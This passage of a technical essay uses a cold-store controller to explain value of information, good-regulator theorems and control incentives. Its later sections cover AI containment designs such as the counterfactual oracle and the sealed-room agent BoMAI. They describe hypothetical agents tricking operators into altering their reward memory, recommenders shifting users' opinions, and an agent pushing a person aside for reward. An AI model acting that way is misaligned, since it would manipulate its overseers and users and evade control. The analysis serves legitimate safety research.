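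A forecast that is right 60 percent of the time has no value to the controller. Even after it predicts mild weather, p is still about 0.14, so the controller chooses high cooling whatever the forecast. The forecast has value only if its accuracy exceeds two-thirds. A distant variable can therefore be statistically relevant to the target without giving the agent a reason to observe it.

This threshold exists because the dial has only two settings. If the controller could adjust the cooling continuously, even weak evidence might shift the best setting slightly and so have a small positive value. Whether the agent would look for that evidence depends on how hard it would be to get.

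### More than one decision

Everitt and colleagues prove their results for a single decision. We can treat choosing a policy for the whole day as one decision, but then the test covers only what the agent might learn before the day starts. To test what it should observe during the day, we need a diagram with several decisions.

When there are several decisions, the test deletes worthless links one at a time until none remain, and the order doesn't affect the result. Suppose a night worker sees the weather and leaves a note. In the morning, another worker reads the note and the wall sensor and sets the cooling. The sensor makes the note worthless, so we delete the link from the note to the cooling decision. Nothing the night worker writes can then affect utility, so we also delete the link from the weather to the note. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that this test is complete too, except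 for links from earlier decisions.

Their proof assumes that the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always satisfies this assumption. The two workers don't satisfy it if the morning worker has only the note, because a tick could mean hot or mild, depending on the night worker's code. For diagrams like this, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves that some of the conditions in a proposed test are necessary, but the rest remain unproven.

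### Replacing the outside with a forecast of its influence

These tests show which observations could help an agent, but not how much of the world it has to model to use them well. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) develops *influence-based abstraction*, which replaces everything outside a local model with a forecast of its effect on that model. A controller that reads the wall every hour could use such a forecast, in place of a model of the atmosphere, to predict the next reading.

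In the House Search example, two robots look for an object, such as a remote control, in a house with several rooms. At each step, a robot can stay where it is or move to an adjacent room. Moving uses energy and sometimes fails, and each step without success may incur a penalty. A robot in the same room as the object detects it with some probability. Detection earns a reward and switches on a "found" flag that both robots can see.

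Robot 2's local model has to include every variable that directly affects its rewards or observations. Here it contains robot 2's location, the remote's location and the flag. "Local" does not have to mean nearby, since the flag has no location at all. The model leaves out robot 1's location, which still matters because robot 1 can find the remote and switch on the flag.

The method has four steps:

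1. Find every arrow that enters the local model from outside. The variable where such an arrow starts is an *influence source*, and the variable where it ends is an *influence destination*. In House Search, the source is robot 1's location at one step and the destination is the flag at the next.
2. Find a set of variables inside the local model whose history screens off the influence sources from the rest of what happens in the local model. This is the *d-separating set*. In House Search, it contains the past values of the flag, the remote's location and robot 2's location.
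3. For each possible history of these variables, work out the probability of each value of the influence source. The collection of these probabilities for all time steps is the *influence point*.
4. Use the influence point to average over the source wherever the local model needs its value.

The last step replaces robot 1's location, l₁, with a weighted average:

P(flag at t + 1 | local state, history) = the sum over l₁ of P(flag at t + 1 | local state, l₁) × P(l₁ | history)

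The history matters because the flag carries information about robot 1. Suppose the remote is in the kitchen, robot 2 is in the hall, and robot 1 is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the bedroom. A robot in the same room as the remote detects it with probability 0.8, so robot 1 has a 0.4 chance of finding it at the first step. If the flag stays off, the probability that robot 1 is in the kitchen falls to 0.1/0.6, or one-sixth. If robot 1 then stays where it is, its chance of finding the remote at the next step is about 0.13. Robot 2 doesn't know where the remote is, so it has to weigh the results for all possible locations.

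Oliehoek and colleagues proved that robot 2's best expected reward is the same whether it plans with this smaller model or with a full model that includes robot 1's location and everything robot 1 has seen and done. They first showed that both models give the same probabilities for the current and next local states, because the d-separating set contains all the information in robot 2's experience about the influence source. Since rewards and observations depend only on local states, both models also predict the same rewards and observations. At the last time step, only the immediate reward is left, so both models give each action the same value. At the step before, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the last step, so the values are the same there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

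The result also applies to a single agent. In the cold store, suppose the local model covers the indoor air, the cooling and the wall. The weather is then the influence source, and the next hour's wall temperature is the destination. The past wall and indoor temperatures can serve as the d-separating set. In the earlier example of the warm front, the probability of a hot wall in the afternoon, given only a mild wall at noon, is 0.22. The controller can use this number without modelling fronts or oceans. A meteorologist could calculate it, or the owner could estimate it from several years of wall readings.

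The proof compares agents that have the same observations, so it does not show that a new observation would be worthless. Suppose the controller has to set the afternoon's cooling at noon. With the probability of 0.22, its best choice is high cooling, which has an expected utility of 0.878. A full model of the atmosphere would not improve on this if the controller could still see only the wall. But if it also learned whether a front was approaching, it could choose low cooling when there was no front, and its expected utility would rise by 0.044 to 0.922.

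### What the forecast costs

Oliehoek and colleagues warn that their method involves a tradeoff, because the influence point still has to be computed. The savings are large in one of their examples, in which a Mars rover is trying to reach a destination and a satellite may send it a planned route. The satellite's decision depends on its battery and on everything it has seen and done, but the rover only needs to know whether and when a plan arrived. With 100 locations for the rover and 10 battery levels, which the satellite reads perfectly, their formulas give 320 million states for the full model at stage 4 and 600 for the local model. But working out how likely the satellite is to send a plan requires tracking 1.6 million combinations of battery level and history.

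An agent that ignores the details of the outside may need a longer memory of what has happened inside. In House Search, this can make the local model larger than the full one. With ten rooms, the full model has about 82 billion states at stage 4 and the local model has about 320 billion. If the remote never moves, the robots start from fixed positions, and their moves never fail, the full model shrinks to about 3 million states and the local model to about 15,000.

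An approximate influence point may be good enough. Oliehoek and colleagues treat learning one as training a system on past sequences to predict the influence source. They cite work in which a planner with a learned forecast outperformed other planners when it had little time to choose each action. They also cite studies of teams of more than 50 agents, where plans that ignored the actual influence of the rest of the team were in some cases essentially optimal. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek derived limits on how much value an agent can lose by using an approximate forecast.

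The influence point also depends on how the outside behaves. Many different search plans for robot 1 could produce the same influence point, and robot 2 has no reason to tell them apart. But if robot 1 starts to search the rooms in a different order, robot 2's forecast may become wrong even though its local model hasn't changed. Robot 2 then needs a new forecast, either recalculated or learned from new data.

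## When reliable control requires a model of outside disturbances

A reliable controller has to cope with heatwaves, worn insulation and other changes its forecasts may not cover. Several theorems appear to show that, to do this, it needs a model of the system it controls or of the disturbances acting on it. If the cold store's controller needed a model of the atmosphere, its local goal would give it a reason to study distant weather after all.

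### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind is the title of a paper by two cybernetics researchers, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby: *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). In their proof, the regulator's action R and the state S of the rest of the system together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator makes the outcome vary as little as possible. They measure this variation by the entropy,

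H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy follows a rule R = h(S), which assigns one action to each state of the system.

For example, suppose that low cooling on a mild day and high cooling on a hot day both leave the store at 5 degrees, while low cooling on a hot day leaves it at 9. One day in five is hot. If a controller uses low cooling on mild days and tosses a coin to choose between low and high on hot days, the store is at 5 degrees with probability 0.9 and 9 degrees with probability 0.1, so the temperature has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the controller always uses high cooling on hot days, the entropy falls to zero.

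The general proof works the same way. A regulator that sometimes gets different outcomes from the same state is not optimal, because it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the one that is more common overall. If two actions give the same outcome, choosing between them at random has no benefit, and dropping one makes the regulator simpler. Conant and Ashby accepted that an unnecessarily complex regulator could be just as successful without being a model in their sense.

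This is a weak sense of "model". John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), objects that the proof lets the regulator see S directly, so a device that only passes on its input would count as a model of a very complex system. A controller that runs at full power every day would also count, because a constant is a function of S. A regulator can also achieve low entropy and still fail. If a heater held the store at exactly 30 degrees, the temperature would have zero entropy, but the milk would spoil. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, another commentary, calls the main result correct but trivial.

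In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator receives data X, keeps a summary M, and later receives more data Y before it acts. Y can change which decision problem, or "game", the regulator faces. The regulator must maximize expected utility while storing as little information as possible. If the set of games is rich enough, M must be equivalent to P(S | X), the probability distribution over the system's state S given X.

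If two possible sets of early data give the same probabilities for S, the regulator should act the same way after either, so remembering which one it received would waste memory. If they give different probabilities, a rich enough set of games includes at least one where the best action differs, so the regulator has to remember which one it received.

Suppose the cold store's controller calculates in the morning the probability p that the wall will be hot in the afternoon, and learns the price of electricity just before it sets the cooling. If high cooling costs c, it is the better choice when p is more than c/0.9. When c is always 0.1, the controller only has to remember whether p is above 1/9, which takes one bit. It would choose high cooling for both p = 0.14 and p = 0.2. But if c is sometimes 0.15, the threshold on those days is about 0.17, and the two cases need different settings. If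 c can take any value between 0 and 0.9, the controller has to remember p itself.

Even then, the controller only has to store a probability for the wall. It can discard the weather report behind that probability, unless it will get more information about the weather before it acts.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that, at least in a deterministic world, an observer can interpret any good regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently as sensor readings arrive. A regulator is good here if it can keep itself and its environment within a target set of states indefinitely, given a suitable start. However, the beliefs depend on how the observer chooses to describe the regulator, and they may be trivial. For example, a cooler with one setting and no sensor might keep a well-insulated store cold,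 but the belief we could attribute to it would never change.

### The internal model principle

*The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) studies linear controllers that must keep working when parts of the system change slightly. It proves that such a controller needs feedback from the variable it regulates, and that the feedback loop must contain a model of the dynamics that generate the disturbances.

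The cold store shows what this means. Let eₜ be the store's temperature minus a target of 5 degrees. The hourly equation from earlier becomes

eₜ₊₁ = 0.9 eₜ + dₜ − Cₜ, where dₜ = 0.1 (Wₜ − 5)

is the heat load from the wall. If the wall stays at 25 degrees, the load is a constant 2 degrees an hour.

A *proportional* controller sets the cooling in proportion to the current error. With Cₜ = 0.4 eₜ, the store settles at 9 degrees, which is too warm. More cooling per degree of error makes the error smaller but can't remove it, because with no error there would be no cooling. If the controller removes more than 1.9 degrees for each degree of error, the temperature swings more widely each hour.

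We can fix this by adding an *integrator*, which keeps a running total of past errors:

Cₜ = 0.4 eₜ + Iₜ, where Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ + 0.1 eₜ

The total I rises while the store is too warm, and it can settle only when the error is zero. The store therefore ends up at exactly 5 degrees, with I equal to 2. If the insulation wears out and the store closes 15 percent of the gap to the wall's temperature each hour instead of 10 percent, the load becomes 3. I then rises to 3 and the store returns to 5 degrees. A controller with its cooling fixed at 2 would let the store warm to almost 12 degrees.

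When the error is zero, the integrator has the same dynamics as a constant load: the load obeys dₜ₊₁ = dₜ, and the integrator obeys Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ.

Now suppose the wall's temperature rises and falls smoothly between 15 and 35 degrees each day. With the same controller, the store's temperature swings by about 2.3 degrees either side of 5. To keep the error at zero, the cooling would have to match the load every hour, so the controller would have to produce a daily cycle while its error signal was zero. An integrator can only produce a constant when its input is zero. The controller also needs an oscillator, which repeats every 24 hours when left alone:

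xₜ₊₁ = 2 cos(15°) xₜ − xₜ₋₁

The daily part of the load obeys the same equation, since 15° is 1/24 of a full circle. Feedback from past errors sets the size and timing of the oscillation. A daily load with a more complicated shape needs more oscillators, with periods of 12 hours, 8 hours and so on.

*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a more general argument that does not need linear equations. The disturbance comes from an *exosystem*, an outside process that drives the controller and the system it controls. Wonham assumes that the whole system settles into a pattern determined by the exosystem, that the error is then zero, and that the controller responds to the outside only when there is an error. Once the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, but the controller still moves in step with the exosystem. If different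 states of the exosystem also produce different states of the controller, the controller's own dynamics must contain a faithful copy of the exosystem's.

Wonham notes that we can drop this last condition if we replace the exosystem with the part of it that the controller can observe. The controller therefore needs a model of the signal that reaches it, but that model may leave out most of the signal's cause. For example, the sun or the ovens in a bakery next door might warm the wall every day. If the daily pattern is the same, the same oscillator cancels the effect of either one, and it contains no information about the source beyond that pattern.

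The principle applies to perfect regulation, which the cold store does not need. Any temperature between 2 and 8 degrees is acceptable, so the controller with only an integrator is good enough unless the wall's daily swing exceeds about 13 degrees either way. A proportional controller with Cₜ = 0.9 eₜ and no integrator is also good enough. It makes the next hour's error equal to the present load, so the store stays between 5 and 8 degrees however the wall temperature varies between 5 and 35.

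A controller can also satisfy the principle and still fail. If the integrator starts at zero with the wall at 25 degrees, the store warms from 5 degrees to about 8.3 in three hours. By the tenth hour it is within half a degree of 5, but the controller has already failed for the day. If the integrator had started at 2, the store would have stayed at 5 degrees throughout, because the controller would have contained the size of the load from the start, as well as a model of its dynamics.

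Conant and Ashby drew a related distinction between responding to errors and responding to their causes. A cow generates more heat if its blood cools, but it normally senses cold air at its skin and responds before its blood temperature falls. A wall sensor similarly lets the cold store's controller react to a hot wall before the store warms up.

### Agents that cope with many changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that can handle a much wider range of changes. They represent the task as a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. A *distributional shift* changes how the environment's variables behave, for example by fixing a variable's value, adding a constant to it, or choosing at random between such changes. In the simplest version, the agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no practice under it. The agent's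 *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy.

Richens and Everitt proved that anyone who knew the best policy for every such shift could reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the *ancestors* of utility, meaning every variable with a directed path to it. This holds for almost all diagrams that meet their assumptions. The exceptions include finely tuned cases where a variable changes the spread of utility but not its average. If the agent has a small regret instead of none, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing. They describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

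The proof uses the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose the utility of the cold-store controller without a wall sensor depends directly on the wall's temperature and the cooling level. To find h, the probability that hot weather makes the wall hot, we tell the controller that the weather will be hot with probability q and that otherwise someone will keep the wall mild. The wall will be hot with probability qh. High cooling is better when qh is more than 1/9, so if the controller switches from low to high cooling at q = 2/9, h must be 1/2. We can find the probability of a hot wall in mild weather the same way. If the two probabilities differ, the weather affects the wall.

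Although the goal concerns only the store, the required model must cover the weather and all of its direct and indirect causes in the diagram. It must also cover a neighbour's thermometer if the controller reads it, because the reading then affects utility through the decision. It can leave out a traffic jam on another continent, which has no path to utility.

The required model extends so far because the agent has to cope with shifts in every variable. For example, it might have to choose the right cooling level after learning only that the ocean is two degrees warmer. If the only shifts are changes in the wall's temperature, and the agent knows about them, it does not need to know how the ocean affects the wall. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still have some causal knowledge, but less.

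A controller with a reliable wall sensor doesn't need the probability of a hot wall, because its best response to each reading is the same whatever the weather. The theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves. But Richens and Everitt count losing an observation as one of their shifts, and a controller that must keep working with a broken sensor does need to know how likely a hot wall is.

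The theorem also assumes that the decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects utility. This assumption fits prediction tasks, but not a thermostat whose cooling changes the temperature it will measure an hour later. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like the thermostat's, but they have not proved it.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent can see the complete state of a finite environment, where it can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. It can pursue goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a particular action in one state leads to another particular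 state. They proved that we can estimate P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. For example, one goal is to get a certain result at most k times in 100 tries of an action, and the other is to get it more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. A good agent chooses the goal that is more likely to succeed, so if its choice changes when k is about 20, the probability P of that result is about 0.2.

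For an optimal agent with n = 101, the error is at most about 0.057 when P is 0.2. When P is 0.001, the error is at most about 0.0045, which is more than four times P. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without learning about rare events. They also tested a version of the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

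The result does not hold for *myopic* agents, which only have to achieve goals one step after they act. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal myopic agent's choices put no limits on P. For example, if every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever those effects were. A myopic agent therefore does not need a model of this kind. But the cold store's goal lasts 24 hours, so this exception does not apply to it.

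Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole environment and agents that sometimes act at random. For random agents, δ has to be less than 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two goals in the proof would be at least half as likely to succeed as the best agent, even if it knew nothing about P. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to be good at choosing between two sequences of subgoals, rather than among many.

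A controller with a single local goal can avoid these requirements because it does not have to achieve many different goals. The proportional controller keeps the store in range by following one fixed rule. An agent that could achieve any temperature pattern in the store would need a much better model of how the store responds to cooling. It would need to model the weather only if its goals included the weather or if it could not predict the store otherwise. A forecast of the wall's temperature, as in influence-based abstraction, might be enough for that prediction.

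Richens and colleagues note that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in the same one. Suppose two variables always change together. If the agent knows how its actions affect the pair, it can plan for any goal without knowing which variable causes the other. But if someone might intervene on one of them, it also needs to know the direction of causation.

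### How much the controller has to predict

If the cold store's equipment can heat and cool as strongly as necessary, its controller needs only a rough estimate of the wall's temperature. Each hour, the controller can cancel the part of the heat load that it predicts, so only the unpredicted part can push the store out of its 6-degree range. The wall contributes a tenth of its temperature each hour. The controller can therefore keep the store in range if it can narrow the wall's temperature to an interval 60 degrees wide, which requires almost no information about the weather.

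If poor insulation raised the wall's contribution to a half, the interval would shrink to 12 degrees. If the wall's temperature varied between 15 and 35 degrees, the controller would then have to measure that temperature, infer it from recent changes in the store, or know roughly where the wall was in its daily cycle. Information about distant weather fronts would be useful only if the wall could change by more than 12 degrees within an hour and nothing nearby gave enough warning.

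## Testing whether the agent gains by influencing the outside

A controller that can read the wall sensor gains nothing from a weather forecast, but it would still gain from milder weather. With the sensor, its best expected utility is 1 on mild days and 0.8 on hot days, or 0.96 on average. If every day were mild, the average would be 1, so making the weather mild would raise its expected utility by 0.04.

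Without the sensor, making the weather mild would raise the controller's best average by 0.12, from 0.88 to 1. Of that gain, 0.08 arises because the controller doesn't know which kind of day it is, and the sensor removes this part. The other 0.04 would remain with any sensor, because even a well-informed controller does worse on hot days.

This happens because observing a variable is different from fixing it. Reading the wall's temperature screens off the weather, but the arrows O → W and W → T are still there. On a milder day, the sensor would have shown a milder temperature and the store would have been easier to cool. If an engineer fixed the wall's temperature, for example by pumping water at a constant 15 degrees through it, the arrow O → W would disappear and milder weather would no longer help the agent.

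### The test for value of control

To define value of control, Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose a new rule, g, for how a variable responds to its causes, as well as its own policy π. The value of control is

max over π and g of E[U] − max over π of E[U].

Their test is to delete the information links that the graph shows to be useless, then look for a directed path from the variable to a utility node. If there is such a path, the variable has value of control under some probabilities that fit the graph; otherwise, it has none under any of them.

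Suppose the controller can read the wall sensor, a weather forecast and a neighbour's thermometer. The sensor makes the other two useless, so we delete their links to the cooling decision. The weather can still have value of control because it affects utility through the path O → W → T → U. The thermometer has no value of control because its only path to utility went through the deleted link. We can delete these links because some optimal policy ignores the useless observations, and under that policy changing the thermometer's reading doesn't affect utility.

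The path from an outside event to the agent's goal can also run through the agent's decision. We saw that without a wall sensor, a forecast that is right 60 percent of the time is worthless. The power to make that forecast always right would be worth 0.08, but the power to fix it at "hot" would be worth nothing. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, call this control for information, as opposed to direct control. In their example, a program recommends how many calories a user should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. Getting the user to exercise more would improve fitness directly, whereas updating the tracker's firmware would help only by making the step count more accurate.

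In the same example, the tracker's designer is the counterpart to the weather. If the program already knows exactly how the firmware works, it learns nothing useful from facts about the designer, but a more skilful designer would have made a better tracker. Dirty gym clothes are the opposite. They can be worth observing because they are evidence of exercise, but dirtying them in some other way would not make anyone fitter.

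### Can the decision reach the variable?

A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot influence it. Everitt and colleagues quote a description of this value as the most a decision-maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control the variable. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always value its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about.

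An instrumental control incentive, by contrast, is possible only if a directed path runs from the agent's own decision through the variable to a utility node. In the formal definition, X_a is the value that X would take if the agent chose a. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some observations and some alternative decision a satisfy

E[U with X replaced by X_a | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

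The left-hand side changes only X and keeps the agent's actual choice. Suppose the wall is hot and the controller has chosen high cooling, for an expected utility of 0.8. If T behaved as though the controller had chosen low cooling, the store would fail and the penalty for high cooling would still apply, so the utility would be −0.1. This differs from 0.8, so the controller has an incentive to control T. The weather would be the same with either cooling level, so replacing O with O_a leaves the expected utility at 0.8, and the controller has no incentive to control O.

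The proof follows the same reasoning. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X_a is the same as X for every a. If no path leads from X to utility, replacing X does not change utility. Conversely, if a path runs from the decision through X to utility, we can choose a model in which each variable on the path after the decision copies the one before it. The agent then chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1, but replacing X with X_0 would lower the utility to 0.

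Neither test depends on what the agent knows about the boundary. Letting the controller read the wall sensor adds an arrow from W to A but leaves every path from the weather to utility intact. So if the controller gained a way to influence the weather, it would still have a reason to use it.

Suppose the controller can make tomorrow's weather mild by taking an action B this evening. The graph now contains the path B → O → W → T → U. The tests cover only one decision, so we treat B as the decision and tomorrow's cooling as a fixed rule, low if the wall is mild and high if it is hot. B is worth taking if its penalty is below 0.04. If B only halved the chance of a hot day, the penalty would have to be below 0.02.

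A measure at the boundary with a small utility penalty can leave an agent with little reason to act beyond it. Since the weather affects the store only through the wall, controlling the weather cannot raise the controller's utility more than controlling the wall could. Suppose an awning keeps the wall mild in all weather, at a utility penalty of 0.01 a day. The controller's utility with the awning is 0.99, so controlling the weather can now add at most 0.01.

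### How the value changes

Let p be the probability of a hot day, c the cost of high cooling and r the probability that it works on a hot day. As long as r is greater than c, making the weather mild is worth

p × (1 − r + c).

This is how often hot days happen, multiplied by how much worse each one is than a mild day.

| Situation | Best expected utility with the wall sensor | Value of making the weather mild |
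|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| High cooling always works | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| High cooling always works and is free | 1 | 0 |
| Half of all days are hot | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The cooler is broken | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A stronger cooler lowers the value to the controller of influencing the weather, and a hotter climate raises it. In this example, the value reaches zero only when the cooler is perfect and using it carries no penalty. A small positive value is not enough to make the controller act, because changing the weather also carries a penalty.

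The gain from influencing the outside also depends on the controller's horizon. If utility adds up from day to day, a single action that made the weather mild for a year would be worth 14.6 to a controller responsible for the whole year, but 0.04 to one responsible for only a day.

The graph is the same in every row of the table, and it contains a path from the weather to utility even where the value is zero. The graphical tests can rule out an incentive but can't measure how strong it is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that their results don't help to compare the strengths of different incentives.

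### Breaking the path

An instrumental control incentive requires an unbroken path from the decision to utility, so we can remove it by cutting the path at any point. One way is to stop the decision from reaching the outside. The original cold-store controller can only turn a dial, so it has no incentive to control the weather. This works only if the graph shows everything the decision can affect. Everitt and colleagues mention a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which no ordinary diagram of the game would show.

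Another way is to stop the outside from affecting the target, as with the water-cooled wall. The controller might still be able to change the weather, but it would gain nothing by doing so. This assumes that no outside influence gets around the wall.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, which alternates between the two cuts. It addresses question-answering systems whose answers can be self-fulfilling. Suppose investors ask a system whether a company will go bankrupt this week. The probability of bankruptcy is 0.1 if they read "no", but rises to 0.95 if they read "yes", because they panic. A system rewarded for being correct does better by answering "yes", which is right 95 percent of the time, than "no", which is right 90 percent of the time.

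In Armstrong's scheme, a biased coin is tossed after each question. If it lands heads, people read the answer and the system's reward is fixed at zero. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later rewards the system for being correct. The answer can therefore influence the company only when it cannot change the reward. If the probability of bankruptcy is 0.1 when nobody reads the answer, the system now has a higher expected reward if it answers "no".

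The scheme fails if someone reads an answer that was supposed to stay secret. The system must also optimize only the reward for the current question, because otherwise it could use the answers that people read to influence its later rewards. It must also be unable to detect how the coin landed, because if it could tell that the coin had landed heads, it would have no incentive to answer correctly.

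### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use a time limit to break the causal path from the outside world to the agent's reward. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. BoMAI tries to maximize its reward for the current episode only. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. BoMAI could still persuade the operator to do something outside, but by then its rewards for the episode would be settled.

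BoMAI has to learn how the world works, so it has to come to believe this. Cohen and colleagues worry that it might instead conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer ends up storing. It could try to trick the operator into starting a process that would later alter the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit all of BoMAI's past experience.

They address this by making BoMAI favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model of the room alone doesn't have to compute what has happened outside until the episode is over. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the episode's rewards needs more memory than the true model. If so, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases. In partial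 support of this assumption, they found that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard.

The guarantee does not specify when BoMAI will settle on harmless models. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper about the same agent, makes only informal claims about its behaviour before then, including that BoMAI should soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens. BoMAI also needs far too much computation to run, because it has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds. And it still has an incentive to influence the operator inside the room, who may reward a convincing answer even if it is wrong.

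Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram with reassuring properties does not guarantee that an agent in the situation it describes will behave well. The agent acts on its own model of the world, which may contain paths missing from the designer's diagram.

### Objectives that ignore some effects

Sometimes we can't physically cut the path. The recommender system described earlier, for example, can hardly avoid affecting its users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the objective instead, so that the system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions would not change this prediction, so the system would have no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. It would still have an incentive to choose posts that a user with the original opinions would like.

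This works only if the prediction leaves out the effects of earlier posts. A model trained on people's clicks after weeks of recommendations might have learned how their opinions change, and rewarding the agent based on that model's predictions could bring back the incentive to influence those opinions. One remedy is to train the model on clicks from people who have each seen only one post.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize this idea. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what we want from it and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Let Z be the delicate variables, and let Z_ā be the values they would have if the agent took a default action ā. A *path-specific objective* scores each action a by

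U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a).

The agent gets credit for what its action does by other routes, but not for what it does by changing Z.

In the cold store, suppose action B makes tomorrow's weather mild but subtracts 0.02 from the score. An ordinary controller takes B, because it scores 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, compared with 0.96 without it. If the weather is delicate and the default is to leave it alone, the objective scores B as if the chance of a hot day were still 0.2. B then scores only 0.96 − 0.02 = 0.94, so the controller doesn't take it. The controller still turns up the cooling if the next day is hot.

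Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar case with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but someone is standing in it, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10. An agent whose objective treats the person as still on the path goes the long way, but takes the short way if the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason. This second agent adapts to changes in the delicate variable, the person's position, without trying to cause them.

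In such a simple case, a designer could add a penalty for barging. Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty, such as when it would require deciding which political opinions a recommender should encourage.

The designer also has to choose what to compare the agent's action with. Farquhar and colleagues consider three options:

- Simulate what would happen to the delicate variables under a policy that the designer trusts. They regard this as the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
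- Use a rule for how the delicate variables usually change. This requires knowing how they would develop naturally.
- Keep the delicate variables at their present values, which works if they would have changed little anyway. The redesigned recommender does this with the user's opinions.

The comparison must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive will return. The designer also needs to know the causal graph and observe at least part of the delicate state, which is difficult when that state is something like a belief. When effects last more than one step, experiments alone can't measure the path-specific score. For example, a post might make a user visit the site more often, which leads to more clicks but also changes the user's opinions. The score combines the clicks from the extra visits with the opinions the user would have had without those visits, and the designer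 can't observe both in the same user. The designer can calculate this score in a simulation, but has to make further assumptions outside a simulation.

### Side effects without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on simulated recommenders, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the topics they were shown. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful, which rewarded recommenders for making their users more predictable.

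When the researchers used path-specific scores to decide which recommenders to copy, users' preferences changed less over the 2,000 steps of training. The three kinds of comparison gave similar results, though the simulated policy did slightly better. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15 percent longer. The scores did not noticeably affect how users' loyalty changed, which was intended because the researchers had not classified loyalty as delicate.

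But removing the incentive to change users' preferences did not stop those preferences from changing. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat, because people became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changed them faster, because it kept showing people the topics they already liked.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate variables to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove that a system is stable, though an example can show that it is unstable. They think stability is more plausible for things that already withstand competing pressures, as political preferences may.

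Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman pointed out that an agent may systematically influence a delicate variable without any incentive to do so if the variable carries information about utility. For example, a recommender scored on a user's original opinions will still choose posts that tend to radicalize the user if those posts best match the original opinions. Carey and colleagues similarly warn that when two variables are proxies for each other, an incentive to control one can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control the other.

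## Counting the agent's own body, power and resources

So far, we have ignored what the cold store's controller needs to keep working. In a real store, the dial works only if the compressor has electricity and the controller's computer is running. Suppose the power fails when the wall is at 25 degrees and the air is at 5. By the hourly equation from earlier, the air warms to 7 degrees after one hour and 8.8 after two, so the controller fails to meet its goal. The power station may be hundreds of kilometres away and exchange no measurable heat with the store, but it is still one of the causes of the store's temperature.

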